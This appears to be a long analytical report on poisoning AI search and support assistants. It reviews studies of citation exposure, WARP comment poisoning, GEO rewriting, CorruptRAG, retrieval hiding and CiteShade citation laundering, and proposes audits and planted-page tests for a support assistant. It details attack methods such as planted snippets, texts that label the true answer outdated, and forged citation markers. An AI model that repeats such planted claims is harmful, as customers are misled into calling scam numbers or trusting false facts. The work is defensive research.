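The 2025 paper's best-known figure, that low-barrier sources make up about 30% of citations, describes only Gemini in the U.S. The paper gives it in both the introduction and the conclusion. Gemini's Japanese share was 19.9%, GPT-5's was 7.2%, and the limits in the table put two more of the six system-country combinations below 20%. Of the other five combinations, only Claude's U.S. share might have been near 30%. A defender should use the figure for the system in question or, better, measure it.

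The averages also hide large differences between parties. In answers about two small American parties, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party, GPT-5 took more than 90% of its 2025 citations from the parties' own sites, while the other systems took up to about 40% of theirs from low-barrier sites. Small parties get less press coverage, so a system that misses the official site has few edited pages to use instead. The discontinued kettle in Tarnwick's list has a similar shortage of edited pages.

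### Why the two rounds show no trend

GPT-5's low-barrier share in Japan fell from 7.2% to almost nothing in eight months, and Gemini's fell from 30.9% to 12.9% in the United States. But the team had also changed the questions, the list of parties and the version of Gemini, and had added user profiles to the instructions, so the declines don't establish that the systems became safer.

Between the two measurements, Claude's American citations to medium-barrier sites rose from 32.3% to 59.3%, and those to party sites fell from 28.1% to 16.5%. The team used the same dated version of Claude Sonnet 4 both times, so the cause was presumably something other than the model, such as the questions, the search service behind the model or the web itself. A team that wants to track a trend has to ask the same questions each time.

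The May 2026 results were also somewhat dated when they appeared. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had both been tested in the round eight months earlier, so the results don't cover the models people had started using since.

### Ruling parties or famous parties?

The largest gap in the 2026 round was between ruling and opposition parties. For questions about the Republicans, who held the U.S. government, party sites received 0.9% of Claude's citations, 0.9% of Gemini's and 10.3% of GPT-5's. For questions about opposition parties, the shares were 21.3%, 19.8% and 86.8%. Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties have a broader attack surface. An earlier Japanese conference paper by the same team reported a similar pattern, with party sites receiving roughly 21% to 90% of citations overall but 20% to 48% for ruling parties.

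The gap appears in these data, but holding power may not cause it. The American comparison is between one large party and a group of the Democrats and three small parties. In the 2025 round, the Democrats were also in opposition, yet they had a low share of citations to their own sites, like the Republicans. In Japan, Komeito was then the junior partner in the governing coalition, yet its own sites generally received 70% to 90% of citations. Fame fits these cases better than power, because journalists and officials write far more about a famous party than it writes about itself.

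The authors also consider this explanation and support it with Google hit counts. Japan's long-ruling Liberal Democratic Party had 47 million hits, against an average of 8.6 million for the other parties. They note that the U.S. Green Party is a counterexample, with 2.19 billion hits and still a high share of citations to its own sites. Both counts are weak evidence because hit counts are rough estimates, and "green party" is also an ordinary phrase that appears on pages about other countries' Greens or about garden parties. The 2026 paper also gives the same counts as the 2025 one, although the list of Japanese parties had changed, so they probably reused the old counts.

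Citing fewer official sources also probably doesn't always mean a larger attack surface. In GPT-5's answers about the Republicans, 10.3% of citations went to party sites and 21.8% to medium-barrier ones. Almost all of the remaining two-thirds must have gone to government, academic or rival-party sites. A governing party announces much of its policy on government websites, where outsiders can't easily plant content. One such source that stood out in 2025 was the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The case that fewer official citations mean a larger attack surface is stronger for Claude and Gemini, because 78.9% and 58.5% of their citations about the Republicans went to medium-barrier sites.

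### Search results or the model's own choice?

A system may cite few official pages because its search returned few, or because the model didn't select the ones it was given. The operator has to change the search in the first case, and how the model selects from the results in the second.

Mochizuki and Noguchi couldn't see the engines' own search results, so they substituted the top ten from Brave, an independent search engine. For each question, they compared the share of official pages in Brave's results with the share in the system's citations. The correlations between the two shares were 0.50 to 0.80 for Claude and 0.21 to 0.45 for GPT-5. For GPT-5, the two shares also differed by 22 to 50 percentage points on average. They conclude that the search step shapes the attack surface, rather than the model's choice among the results.

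This is plausible for Claude and Gemini but not established. Claude's shares matched Brave's most closely for the Republicans, differing by 0.3 points on average, but both were close to zero and could hardly have differed by much. The correlation could also arise because some parties publish little, so that both Brave and Claude find little from them, even if Claude never uses a search engine like Brave's. For GPT-5, the evidence points the other way, if anything. In Japan it cited official sites far more often than they appeared in Brave's results, so either its search works very differently or the model filters heavily.

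Brave is also only a rough substitute. Mochizuki and colleagues argue that its results are comparable in quality to Google's and Bing's, but two good search engines can still return different pages. They cite a 2025 study by Chen and others that found that the overlap between such systems' citations and Google's results ranged from about 15% to 50%, depending on the subject.

In 2025 the team could study GPT-5's citations more directly, because OpenAI's API returned the pages the system had visited as well as the ones it cited. Cited pages tended to have more links and bulleted lists than visited pages that GPT-5 didn't cite, and in Japanese they also tended to be shorter. Some of these differences were only marginally significant, and none of them proves that layout caused the citation. Anyone who plants a page controls its layout, so these features give no protection against poisoned sources.

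### The null result for user profiles

A generative search engine may have a lot of information about its user, so an auditor has to decide whether to test it with different kinds of users. Mochizuki and Noguchi compared a politically neutral user who knew nothing about politics, a well-informed progressive and a well-informed conservative. They put each description into the system's instructions before asking the questions.

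The profile made almost no difference to which publishers the systems cited. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one, was 0.020 for the U.S. and 0.019 for Japan, and neither result was statistically significant. The choice of system had a larger effect, with a V of 0.328 in the U.S. and 0.250 in Japan. Whether the user shared the party's ideology had a detectable but small effect for Gemini and Claude in the U.S., with a V of about 0.1 or less.

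This null result is based on thousands of citations, so it is fairly convincing for political leaning. It doesn't cover age, gender or education, which were excluded to save money, or a user's location or past conversations. An auditor with a limited budget can reasonably skip political profiles and spend the money on more runs. Location is worth testing separately when the right answer depends on it, as with a support number or a warranty period.

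### How much of the answer a source accounts for

Counting citations treats a source behind one short sentence the same as a source behind half the answer. The 2026 paper therefore adds two scores. The *domination score* is the share of the answer's text that has a given source's marker attached:

$$D(c) = \frac{\text{characters in the sentences that cite } c}{\text{characters in the whole answer}}$$

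Aggarwal and colleagues used a similar measure that counted words. The newer version counts characters because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. A group's weight in the answer is the sum of its sources' scores.

The *citation grounding score* measures how closely the answer resembles the cited page. A smaller language model turns every sentence of the answer, $l_1, \dots, l_k$, and every sentence of the page, $u_1, \dots, u_n$, into a vector. The score is the similarity of the closest pair:

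$$G(c) = \max_{j,\,m}\ \mathrm{sim}(l_j, u_m)$$

The team set the limits for high and low scores using sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity from 0 to 5. In English, a score of 0.90 or more counts as high and one below 0.80 as low. The Japanese limits are 0.85 and 0.70, because the vectors of Japanese sentences may be less similar even when the meaning is the same. The 2025 round had used the English limits for both languages.

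Official sites had a larger share of the text than of the citations for every system in both countries, by 13.1 points for Gemini in Japan and 3.9 points for GPT-5 in the U.S. Low-barrier sources accounted for 9.8% of the text in Gemini's Japanese answers but 17.2% of the citations. The answers also resembled official pages more closely than other cited pages. Official sites received 42.1% of GPT-5's low-grounding citations in Japan and 89.2% of its high-grounding ones. The exception was Claude in the U.S., where official sites had their largest share, 27.5%, among low-grounding citations.

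Mochizuki and Noguchi take this to mean that sources with lower barriers contribute less to the answer and that the systems reflect them less faithfully. This describes the averages fairly, but a defender still has to worry about sources that contribute little text. If the warranty answer is 1,000 characters long and the sentence with the reseller's "five years" takes up 60 of them, the forum post has a domination score of only 6%, yet it supplied the one fact the customer wanted.

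The grounding score has two further problems as a safety measure. It uses the best match anywhere in the answer, so a page can score highly because it resembles a sentence that cites a different source. It also measures resemblance, so a citation to Tarnwick's page could score well in an answer that gets the warranty period wrong, since "the K2 has a two-year warranty" closely resembles "the K2 has a five-year warranty". Neither score measures source influence, which is how much the answer would change without the page. Measuring that requires a different experiment.

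### How far the results carry

The two papers measure exposure. The researchers didn't plant anything or look for malicious pages, and they say their framework doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed. GPT-5's 0.1% is therefore not an attack success rate, and Gemini's 17.2% doesn't mean that a forum post has a one-in-six chance of getting into an answer. Most low-barrier pages are harmless, and a new one would still have to rank well enough for the system to fetch it.

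Both papers cover only questions about political parties, which are unusual because almost every party has an official site that states its positions. The authors name health and finance as subjects for later work. Alyukov and colleagues' study of the Pravda network independently supports the finding that citations depend heavily on the system. It is also a reminder that an audit of citations can miss a system that repeats false claims without citing their source.

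The authors also have a commercial interest. Three of the four work for QueryLift, a Japanese start-up with four employees, founded in 2025. According to Compalyze (2026), a Japanese company database that uses AI to write its profiles from public information, QueryLift monitors what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say about a client's brand, tracks how often they cite the client's own site, and produces "defence content" for them to cite instead of other people's pages. A finding that AI systems cite official sites too rarely helps that business, as does the authors' proposal to set target proportions of official and other sources for each subject. This is a reason to check claims such as the 30%, but not to dismiss the data. The team has published its questions and answers, so others can repeat the classification. Some of the results also don't help QueryLift sell its services, including the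 result that GPT-5 almost entirely avoided low-barrier pages.

### An audit of the support assistant

Tarnwick runs the assistant, so unlike these outside researchers, it can log every page the assistant fetches and every page it cites, and doesn't need Brave. A low-barrier page that the assistant often fetches but never cites also belongs in the audit, since it may still affect the answer.

The team should take its questions from customers' own messages, because a customer who types "kettle leaking who do I call" may get different pages from one who asks for the official support number. It should report the results for each kind of question separately. Descaling is the most common subject, so in a combined average, thousands of harmless answers about it would hide a problem with phone numbers.

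Five runs per question are enough to estimate broad shares over a few hundred questions, but far too few to find a rare bad page. If a page with a false support number appears in one answer out of twenty, five runs have only a 23% chance of showing it, and the team would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. That many runs are worthwhile for contact questions but not for questions about descaling.

The team should then save the questions and rerun them every few months, and also whenever it changes the model or the search provider. Claude Sonnet 4's citations shifted by more than 20 points between the two rounds even though the model's version stayed the same, so a team that reran its audit only after model updates could miss a shift that large.

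## Testing whether a planted page reaches the answer

Tarnwick's security team can't learn from a citation audit whether the assistant would repeat a false claim. To find out, they have to plant one without misleading real customers. The test should also show whether the search or the model stops a planted page, because a search that retrieves bad pages needs a different fix from a model that accepts their claims.

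### A test that misleads nobody

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe a simulation called GEOSTORM that keeps planted text off the live web. The Cornell Tech researchers put a program between an AI agent and its search service. The agent's searches return real results. If these include a page the researchers have picked, the program adds the planted text to the agent's copy only. Otherwise it adds nothing, so the planted text reaches the agent only if its own searches find the page.

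Tarnwick can test its own assistant in much the same way:

1. Invent a false claim that is harmless and easy to search for. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov used made-up restaurants, dating apps and services, because a made-up name is unlikely to get into an answer by any other route. For contact questions, Tarnwick can use a phone number from the ranges that regulators set aside for films and television.
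2. Run the questions without the planted text and save the searches, the fetched pages and the answers. If the invented name appears in any of them, it isn't unique enough.
3. Run the same questions with the planted text, several times each.
4. For every run, record separately whether the assistant fetched the page, whether the answer contains the claim, and which source the answer cites for it.

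For the customer forum, the team can copy its own index, add the false post to the copy and see whether the retriever returns it. Replaying saved search results takes less work and keeps everything constant except the planted text. But a replay tests only the model, because saved results can't show whether a new page would have ranked.

The clean run is for checking whether the planted claim itself reached the answer, which a general comparison of the two answers won't show. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compared reports that contained an invented name with clean reports on the same question and found an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical. Pairs of clean reports on rephrased questions about the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80, so one false sentence changes an answer less than rephrasing the question does.

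The log should also record the text the model received, since an assistant can fetch a page and then cut the relevant part. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists web-page parsing and limits on context length among the factors that earlier work often neglected. If a planted paragraph is at the bottom of a long page, the model may never receive it, and the team would wrongly credit the model with good judgement.

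An ordinary user of a commercial search engine can't intercept its searches, so to run this test they would have to publish the false claim, as with the BBC's hot-dog page. The American radio programme Marketplace describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Such stunts show that a planted claim can reach the answer, but a single success doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

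### Three probabilities, multiplied

The counts from step 4 fit together as a chain:

$$P(\text{fetched, used and cited}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{fetched}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{used})$$

The bar means "given that", so the middle factor covers only the runs in which the assistant fetched the page. "Used" means that the planted claim appears in the answer. Suppose Tarnwick plants a false support number in two places and gets these results (the figures are invented):

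| Place of the false number | Runs | Assistant fetched the page | Answer gave the number | Answer cited the page for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post in Tarnwick's customer forum | 200 | 120 | 48 | 42 |
| Page on an outside website | 200 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The forum post reaches the answer at a rate of 60% × 40% × 87.5% = 21%, and the outside page at 5% × 70% × 86% = 3%. A test that handed each page directly to the model would have skipped the first factor and given success rates of about 40% and 70%. Based on that test, the team would have fixed the outside web first, although the forum post reached about seven times as many answers.

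The expected loss depends only on the first two factors, because a customer who calls a false number loses money whether or not the answer cites a source. Tarnwick earlier estimated that contact questions put $600,000 a month at stake. An outside page that reaches 3.5% of answers would account for $21,000 a month while it stayed online. Using the 70% figure would give an estimate of $420,000 a month, which is twenty times too high.

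A test that starts after retrieval is still useful when the assistant rarely fetches the planted page. Seven successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and waiting for a hundred fetches would take 2,000 runs. The team can instead insert the page directly to measure the middle factor, then multiply by the retrieval rate from ordinary runs. It has to insert the page alongside the other results that real searches return, because a planted claim is more likely to succeed when little else answers the question.

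### WARP: altering pages that agents already read

GEOSTORM was designed to test an attack that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov call Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). WARP targets deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict those searches, but the same public pages keep appearing in the results. For example, an agent retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a group comparing two vacuum cleaners. The WARP attacker therefore adds a comment to a page that already ranks, rather than building a new page and hoping that it will.

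The researchers tested three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 groups, such as brunch in Detroit and how to cancel a broadband contract. All three used Google results and the small model GPT-4o-mini. In the main test, they altered one page for each agent and group, choosing the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in runs without altered pages. Most of these pages were on Reddit. The researchers added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the page's search snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link.

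Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* reported that the invented names appeared in 38% to 51% of reports when agents retrieved an altered page, and in up to 62% when the researchers altered several. The paper's results section confirms these figures. It gives the 38–51% as the share of reports that mention the invented name, counting only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Over all runs, the range was 22% to 37%. The paper's abstract describes the 38–51% less precisely, as the share of generated reports that cite the attacker's content.

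| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invention, if retrieved | Named the invention, all runs | Cited the altered page, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 60.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

Co-STORM looks the most vulnerable if we count only the runs that retrieved the altered page, and the paper ranks it that way. Over all runs, STORM repeated the invented information more often than Co-STORM, because it searches more widely and found the page more often. No agent mentioned invented information without having retrieved the page.

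The experiment starts with the planted words already in the snippet, so even 22–37% isn't the chance that a real comment would succeed. A real attacker needs the moderators to leave the comment up, the search engine to index it, and the snippet to show those 13 words out of a thread of perhaps a thousand. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov acknowledge that they didn't measure moderation or indexing delays. They also picked the pages from the agents' search logs. An attacker can get similar logs by running a copy of an open-source agent, but has to guess the pages from ordinary searches if the agent is commercial.

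A second test removes the assumption about snippets. The agents received full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, and the researchers altered three pages per group instead of one. The invented name appeared in 19% of all Co-STORM reports, 31% of STORM's and 18% of OmniThink's. Co-STORM's rate after retrieval was 52.5%, slightly higher than in the one-page snippet test, yet its overall rate had fallen by more than a third because it retrieved an altered page in only 35.7% of runs. Anyone who looked only at the rate after retrieval would have thought that nothing had changed. (The abstract attributes these results to poisoning an entire subreddit, but they come from the three-page test.)

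#### What the citation count includes

Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved the page, but named the fabricated item in only about half of those reports. An altered thread still contains real people's comments, and an agent may cite the thread for those comments. A defender who counts citations to the altered page would therefore overcount successful attacks.

An agent can also make the opposite error, an unplanned form of citation laundering in which it credits a planted claim to other pages. In one of the paper's examples, OmniThink praised an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited the websites of two real competitors for the praise. The altered Reddit thread was third in the source list. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recorded whether a report cited the altered page anywhere, so their figures don't give the last factor of the chain, the share of planted claims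 that the agent credited to the planted page.

#### How far the rates travel

The question's topic affects the result at least as much as the choice of agent. Once the agents had retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. The authors guess that the model handles unknown currencies more cautiously. Each percentage comes from a few questions, so the exact values mean little. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved an altered page, probably because health authorities and similar sites fill those search results.

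After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of supplement forums reported that people were already trying this on their forums. The researchers then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums, with planted snippets about a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved planted text for 99 questions and mentioned the compound in 46 reports, which is 46% of those 99 and 10% of all the questions. The questions were more varied than in the main test, where the researchers had chosen subjects on which people consult forums. The 10% is therefore probably a better guide to a mixed workload, though good sources on supplements are scarce too.

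The researchers didn't fully test the attack on commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false claims. They only counted the agents' citations. User-generated pages received 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. An attacker who relies on Reddit comments would seem to have far fewer chances to influence OpenAI's agent, unless it reads such pages without citing them.

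### Does writing for citations work?

WARP attackers use a page that already ranks. Others write their own page and try to make the model more likely to use it. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimization to help honest publishers do the same. They had a language model rewrite one of the five pages behind an answer in nine ways and measured how much of the answer drew on that page, giving more weight to text near the top of the answer. Adding quotations raised the average score from 19.3 to 27.2 (the source of the well-known 40% figure), adding statistics raised it to 25.2, and stuffing the page with search keywords lowered it to 17.7. In a test on Perplexity, adding quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

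The additions don't have to be true for any of this to work, so an attacker can simply invent statistics. In one of the paper's examples, the rewritten passage says that robotic involvement in work has risen by 70%, a figure that the rewriting step added.

A larger test found much weaker effects. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) applied nine rewriting methods, seven of them from the original study, to more than 16,000 documents in six subject areas, and measured whether a model cited the rewritten page earlier in its answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the improvement was statistically significant in three of 54 combinations of method and subject, all of them product recommendations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method worked. The best rewriting, a summary added at the top of the page, moved a retail product up by 0.36 places on average, while putting the unchanged page first in the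 model's input moved it up by 2.77.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different measures, since a page can fill more of an answer without the model citing it earlier. That point is fair, but they also claim that the original study's position-adjusted scores generally decrease. In its published table, those scores rise almost as much as the plain word counts. The measures therefore don't fully explain the disagreement, and the different questions and models may also have contributed.

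Later methods look stronger. *E-GEO* (2025) tested product descriptions on five generative engines and found that automatically tuned rewriting instructions beat fifteen handwritten ones by a wide margin. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) presents AutoGEO, which extracts an engine's preferences and rewrites pages to match them. The paper reports consistent gains over earlier methods on three datasets.

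But *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most of this research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed, so the first factor in the chain is 100% both before and after rewriting. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticizes this simplification and restores the search steps. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that in SAGEO Arena's test on 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 16% less likely to reach the top ten after a second ranking. Final citations fell by 6%. Applying AutoGEO to the body alone could produce larger losses.

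If these are relative changes, the rewriting helped the pages that still reached the top ten. Presence in the top ten fell to 84% of its old level, but citations fell only to 94%, so a page in the top ten became about 12% more likely to be cited. This gain was too small to make up for the pages that dropped out, but a test with a fixed set of pages would have made the rewriting look successful.

Commercial engines seem to behave similarly. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), an observational study of engines in public use, traces most of the variation in citations to retrieval, so the search step is the better place for a defender to look first. Planted claims could still do harm once they are retrieved. Puerto and colleagues tested honest rewriting and explicitly excluded malicious content, and how early a model cites a page doesn't show whether its answer repeats a false claim from that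 page.

### One document, or several attackers

CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, plants a single text per question and can produce a false answer even when true texts are present. One part of the planted text repeats the target question so that a retriever that ranks by similarity will return it. The other part presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, which exploits models' tendency to trust newer information. The attacker doesn't need to outnumber the true texts because the planted one discredits them.

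There may also be few relevant texts to discredit. Zhang and colleagues checked the five texts that an ordinary system retrieved for each of 50 questions, and for most questions fewer than three were truly relevant. A second version of the attack uses a language model to rewrite the planted text as connected prose, so that it also affects related questions.

The attacker needs no access to the stored texts, the retriever or the model, but must be able to add a document and must know the question and its correct answer. This is realistic for Tarnwick's forum, where a scammer can guess that customers will ask for the support number. It is harder on the open web, because the system rewrites the question and an ordinary search engine ranks pages by more than similarity. Tarnwick could use the warranty as a test case, comparing a planted forum post that claims the two-year period has changed with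 one that only gives the wrong period.

Most experiments have a single attacker, but *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies several competing attackers. Studies of honest optimization give some idea of the effects of competition. When Aggarwal and colleagues added source references to all five pages at once, the page ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top-ranked page lost 30%. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain per page shrank as more pages used the same method, and approached zero when all of them did.

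Competition between attackers doesn't necessarily help customers, though. If two gangs post different false numbers for Tarnwick, each may get into fewer answers than it would alone, but a customer who calls either number still loses money. Tarnwick should run some tests with both numbers planted and count the answers that contain at least one of them.

### Hiding the page with the right answer

An attacker can also get a false claim into an answer by keeping competing pages from being retrieved. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that makes a chosen page harder to retrieve. They call it "query-agnostic" because the attacker doesn't know the question, the retriever or the rest of the collection. The attacker can add a few words to the page, as a Wikipedia editor or a forum member can.

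The attack relies on the way retrievers place texts on the same subject close together. The attacker has a language model write questions that the page might answer. A stand-in retriever, $g$, then guides the choice of added words so that the altered page $d'$ ends up far from even the closest question $X$ on the subject $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\min_{d'} \max_{X \in \mathcal{X}} \mathrm{sim}(g(d'), g(X))$$

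The procedure alternates between changing the added words to move the page away from the sample questions and changing the questions to bring them closer to the page again. If the page ends up far from all the questions on the stand-in retriever, it will probably also be far from a real user's question on a different retriever.

In practice the effect was mostly modest. Li and colleagues added ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct documents in four test collections and tried seven retrievers. For the worst-affected retriever, which belongs to the same model family as the stand-in, the share of correct documents among the top 50 results fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. For the other six, it fell by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. A second ranking step can't recover the missing documents, because it only reorders pages that the first step found.

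The attack barely works in reverse, to promote a document. In a test with one random document and unrelated questions, it raised the document's share of appearances in the top 50 from 0.2% to 0.6%. The researchers don't expect it to push a relevant page higher either. The paper is therefore not evidence that an attacker can get any page retrieved without knowing the question.

Hiding a correct page matters most when it is the only one that answers the customer's question, because losing it leaves a data void. If only one forum thread warns about a false support number, an attacker could make the thread harder to find by adding a few odd words in a reply. The attacker can't do this to Tarnwick's help pages, which only staff can edit. Tarnwick's tests should still record which correct pages disappear from the results, because a log of planted pages alone would miss this attack.

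### One vendor's comparison of five models

Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI applications, compared how readily different models repeat a planted claim. Underhill (2026) reports in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* that the company's researchers built a plausible website of gluten-free recipes containing one dangerous falsehood, that colloidal silver can heal coeliac disease. They tried 24 optimization techniques in 5,525 runs.

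The most effective tactic was to surround the page with invented editorial articles that repeated the claim. Llama-4-Maverick then promoted it in 92% of runs, and in 98% when the page was also laid out as a list. GPT-4o-mini reached 84% with the same combination. DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted, and Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted.

The 98% is the best result from many attempts, on the weakest of five models, in a test by a company that benefits when people are alarmed. Underhill also doesn't say whether the models found the pages by searching or were given them directly, so the figure can't be read as an overall risk. The difference between models is more useful, because GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the WARP agents' reports, was one of the two most susceptible. Those agents might have done better with a less susceptible model.

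### Why the published rates don't belong on one scale

| Study | Access the attacker needs | Planted or altered documents | Live or simulated web | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, snippets | Can post on a public page that the agent often retrieves | 1 per group of questions | Real Google results, altered on the way to the agent | Invented name in 22–37% of all reports |
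| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, full threads | The same | 3 per group | Real results, with threads from an archive | Invented name in 18–31% of all reports |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Owns a page that the engine has already retrieved | 1 of 5 in the main test | Saved Google results, plus a test on Perplexity | Page's weighted share of the answer up by as much as 41% |
| Puerto and colleagues | Owns a page that the engine has already retrieved | From 1 to all | Fixed sets of documents | Earlier citation in 3 of 54 cases |
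| Zhang and colleagues, CorruptRAG | Can add a text; knows the question and correct answer | 1 per question | Closed collections | Higher success than four earlier attacks |
| Li and colleagues | Can add ten tokens to the page to be hidden | Every correct document | Closed collections | Correct documents in the top 50 down by 0.4–6.7 points |
| Lasso Security, as reported by Underhill | Runs several websites | A page and several supporting articles | Unclear | False claim promoted in up to 98% of runs |

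The percentages in the last column can't be compared directly because the studies measure different outcomes and divide by different totals. The outcomes include an invented name in a report, a larger share of the text, an earlier citation and a missing correct page. The WARP figures include runs in which the agent never retrieved the altered page, whereas the optimization studies start from pages already retrieved. Even two studies that counted the same outcome would differ in how much true material conflicted with the planted claim. An invented restaurant can join a list of brunch recommendations for Detroit without contradicting anything, but a false warranty period has to replace the true one.

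Some comparisons within a single study are safer because the questions and scoring stay the same. Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall WARP rate on all three agents, for example from 30.7% to 40.9% on Co-STORM. It is therefore worth varying the number of planted posts in Tarnwick's forum test, but Tarnwick has to measure the rate on its own assistant.

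## Checking whether the cited source caused the answer

In Tarnwick's invented test, 48 answers repeated the false support number from the customer forum, and 42 of them cited the forum post for it. If one of the other six cited Tarnwick's help page, a customer would think the company itself had published the scammer's number. The team could easily recognize this citation laundering in the test because it had planted the post. On the live system, nobody knows which page to suspect, so the team has to start from the answer and work out which source caused it.

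### How an attacker gets another source blamed

Guo's laundering attack, CiteShade, dates from September 2026. Each test question comes with three sources, two of which contain the evidence for the correct answer. The attacker replaces the third. The attacker also chooses a wrong answer, $y^*$, and one of the two good sources, $S_b$, to which the wrong answer should be attributed.

In the strongest version, the hybrid attack, a separate language model writes a short encyclopedia-style passage that states the wrong answer as fact. The attacker tries different passages on the target system until one makes it give the wrong answer, which takes about three attempts per question. The attacker then adds a sentence that puts the citation marker of $S_b$ next to the false claim. The passage contains no instructions to the model, so a filter for hidden instructions wouldn't catch it.

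### What steers a citation

A source's position in the list affects how often a model cites it. With no attack, Guo's reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, cited the first of three sources in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. Guo then tried five simpler versions of the attack in two orders. They produced laundered answers for 0% to 6% of questions when the trusted source came first, and for 6% to 13% when it came second and the planted source came last. Guo attributes this increase to the model's citation habits, but part of it came from wrong answers becoming more common in the second order (from 27% to 48% for a plain false statement).

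Labels also affect which source the model cites. When Guo swapped the labels on the sources, the model cited the label "S1" twice as often as the text that had originally carried it. A marker inside a source's text can also affect citations, because the model may copy it as a likely next word. This effect was small on the reference model. The planted passage alone led the model to cite the trusted source in 13% of answers, the added marker raised this to 14%, and the favourable order raised it to 25%.

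Information about who wrote a source can change citations too. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 lists in which only one document contained the answer. They labelled each document as written by a human or a language model, and found that the labels changed the quality of the citations by 3% to 18%. All three models favoured documents labelled as human-written, even when the researchers changed only the labels. Llama 3 cited the right document for 77.6% of questions when that document was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written, and for 69.6% when the labels were swapped. For GPT-4 the figures were 74.0% and 70.6%.

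These models are now old, and the study involved no attacker. But a page's owner can easily add a label claiming human authorship, and Abolghasemi and colleagues point out that publishers could use such labels to draw citations to their own content.

### Many wrong answers, fewer laundered ones

Guo tested six open-weight models on 100 questions each from MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. Most of the questions require facts from more than one source. On MultiModalQA, the reference model gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time without the hybrid attack and 68% of the time with it. When Guo shuffled the words of the third source instead of replacing it with a false passage, the rate stayed at 1%, so the increase depended on the false content.

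An answer counts as laundered if it gives the attacker's answer and also cites $S_b$. On the reference model this happened for 13% of the MultiModalQA questions. The other models varied widely:

| Model | Cited $S_b$, no attack (MultiModalQA) | Attacker's answer, hybrid attack (MultiModalQA) | Laundered, hybrid attack (MultiModalQA) | Laundered, no attack (HotpotQA) | Laundered, hybrid attack (HotpotQA) |
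|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (reference) | 25% | 68% | 13% | 3% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 7% | 49% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 11% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 12% | 38% |

The paper's highest laundering rate, 84%, is also from Gemma, but for a version of the attack that openly tells the model which source to cite.

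Even without an attack, 13% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the HotpotQA questions met the definition of laundering, so the attack added only six percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan give a more extreme example of why this baseline matters. In their own test, they copied a few words of an answer into another passage. When the model had already cited that passage for a different sentence, it cited the edited version in 79% to 90% of cases. Because the model had cited all of these passages before the edit, the high rates are not evidence of a strong effect.

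Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites. The table supports this for Qwen2-VL-2B, which hardly ever cites and so can't launder. But among the other five models, Gemma has the most laundering on MultiModalQA with a middling citation rate, and Qwen3-8B has the least even though its citation rate is the second highest. Across all six, the rank correlation between citation rate and laundering is about 0.4, which is weak evidence with so few models.

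The reference model cited $S_b$ in 25% of its MultiModalQA answers under the hybrid attack, the same rate as with no attack. Of the six models, only Gemma cited $S_b$ more often under attack on that question set. In most of these cases, the attack seems to have changed the answer while the model kept citing roughly as usual. An attacker may not need to influence which page the model cites if the model already tends to cite a respectable one.

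Telling the model to cite more doesn't help. Guo also tested a prompt that required a citation for every claim, and laundering rose for all four of the simpler attacks reported. For example, it rose from 13% to 29% for the attack that gives open instructions.

### Measuring a source's influence by deleting it
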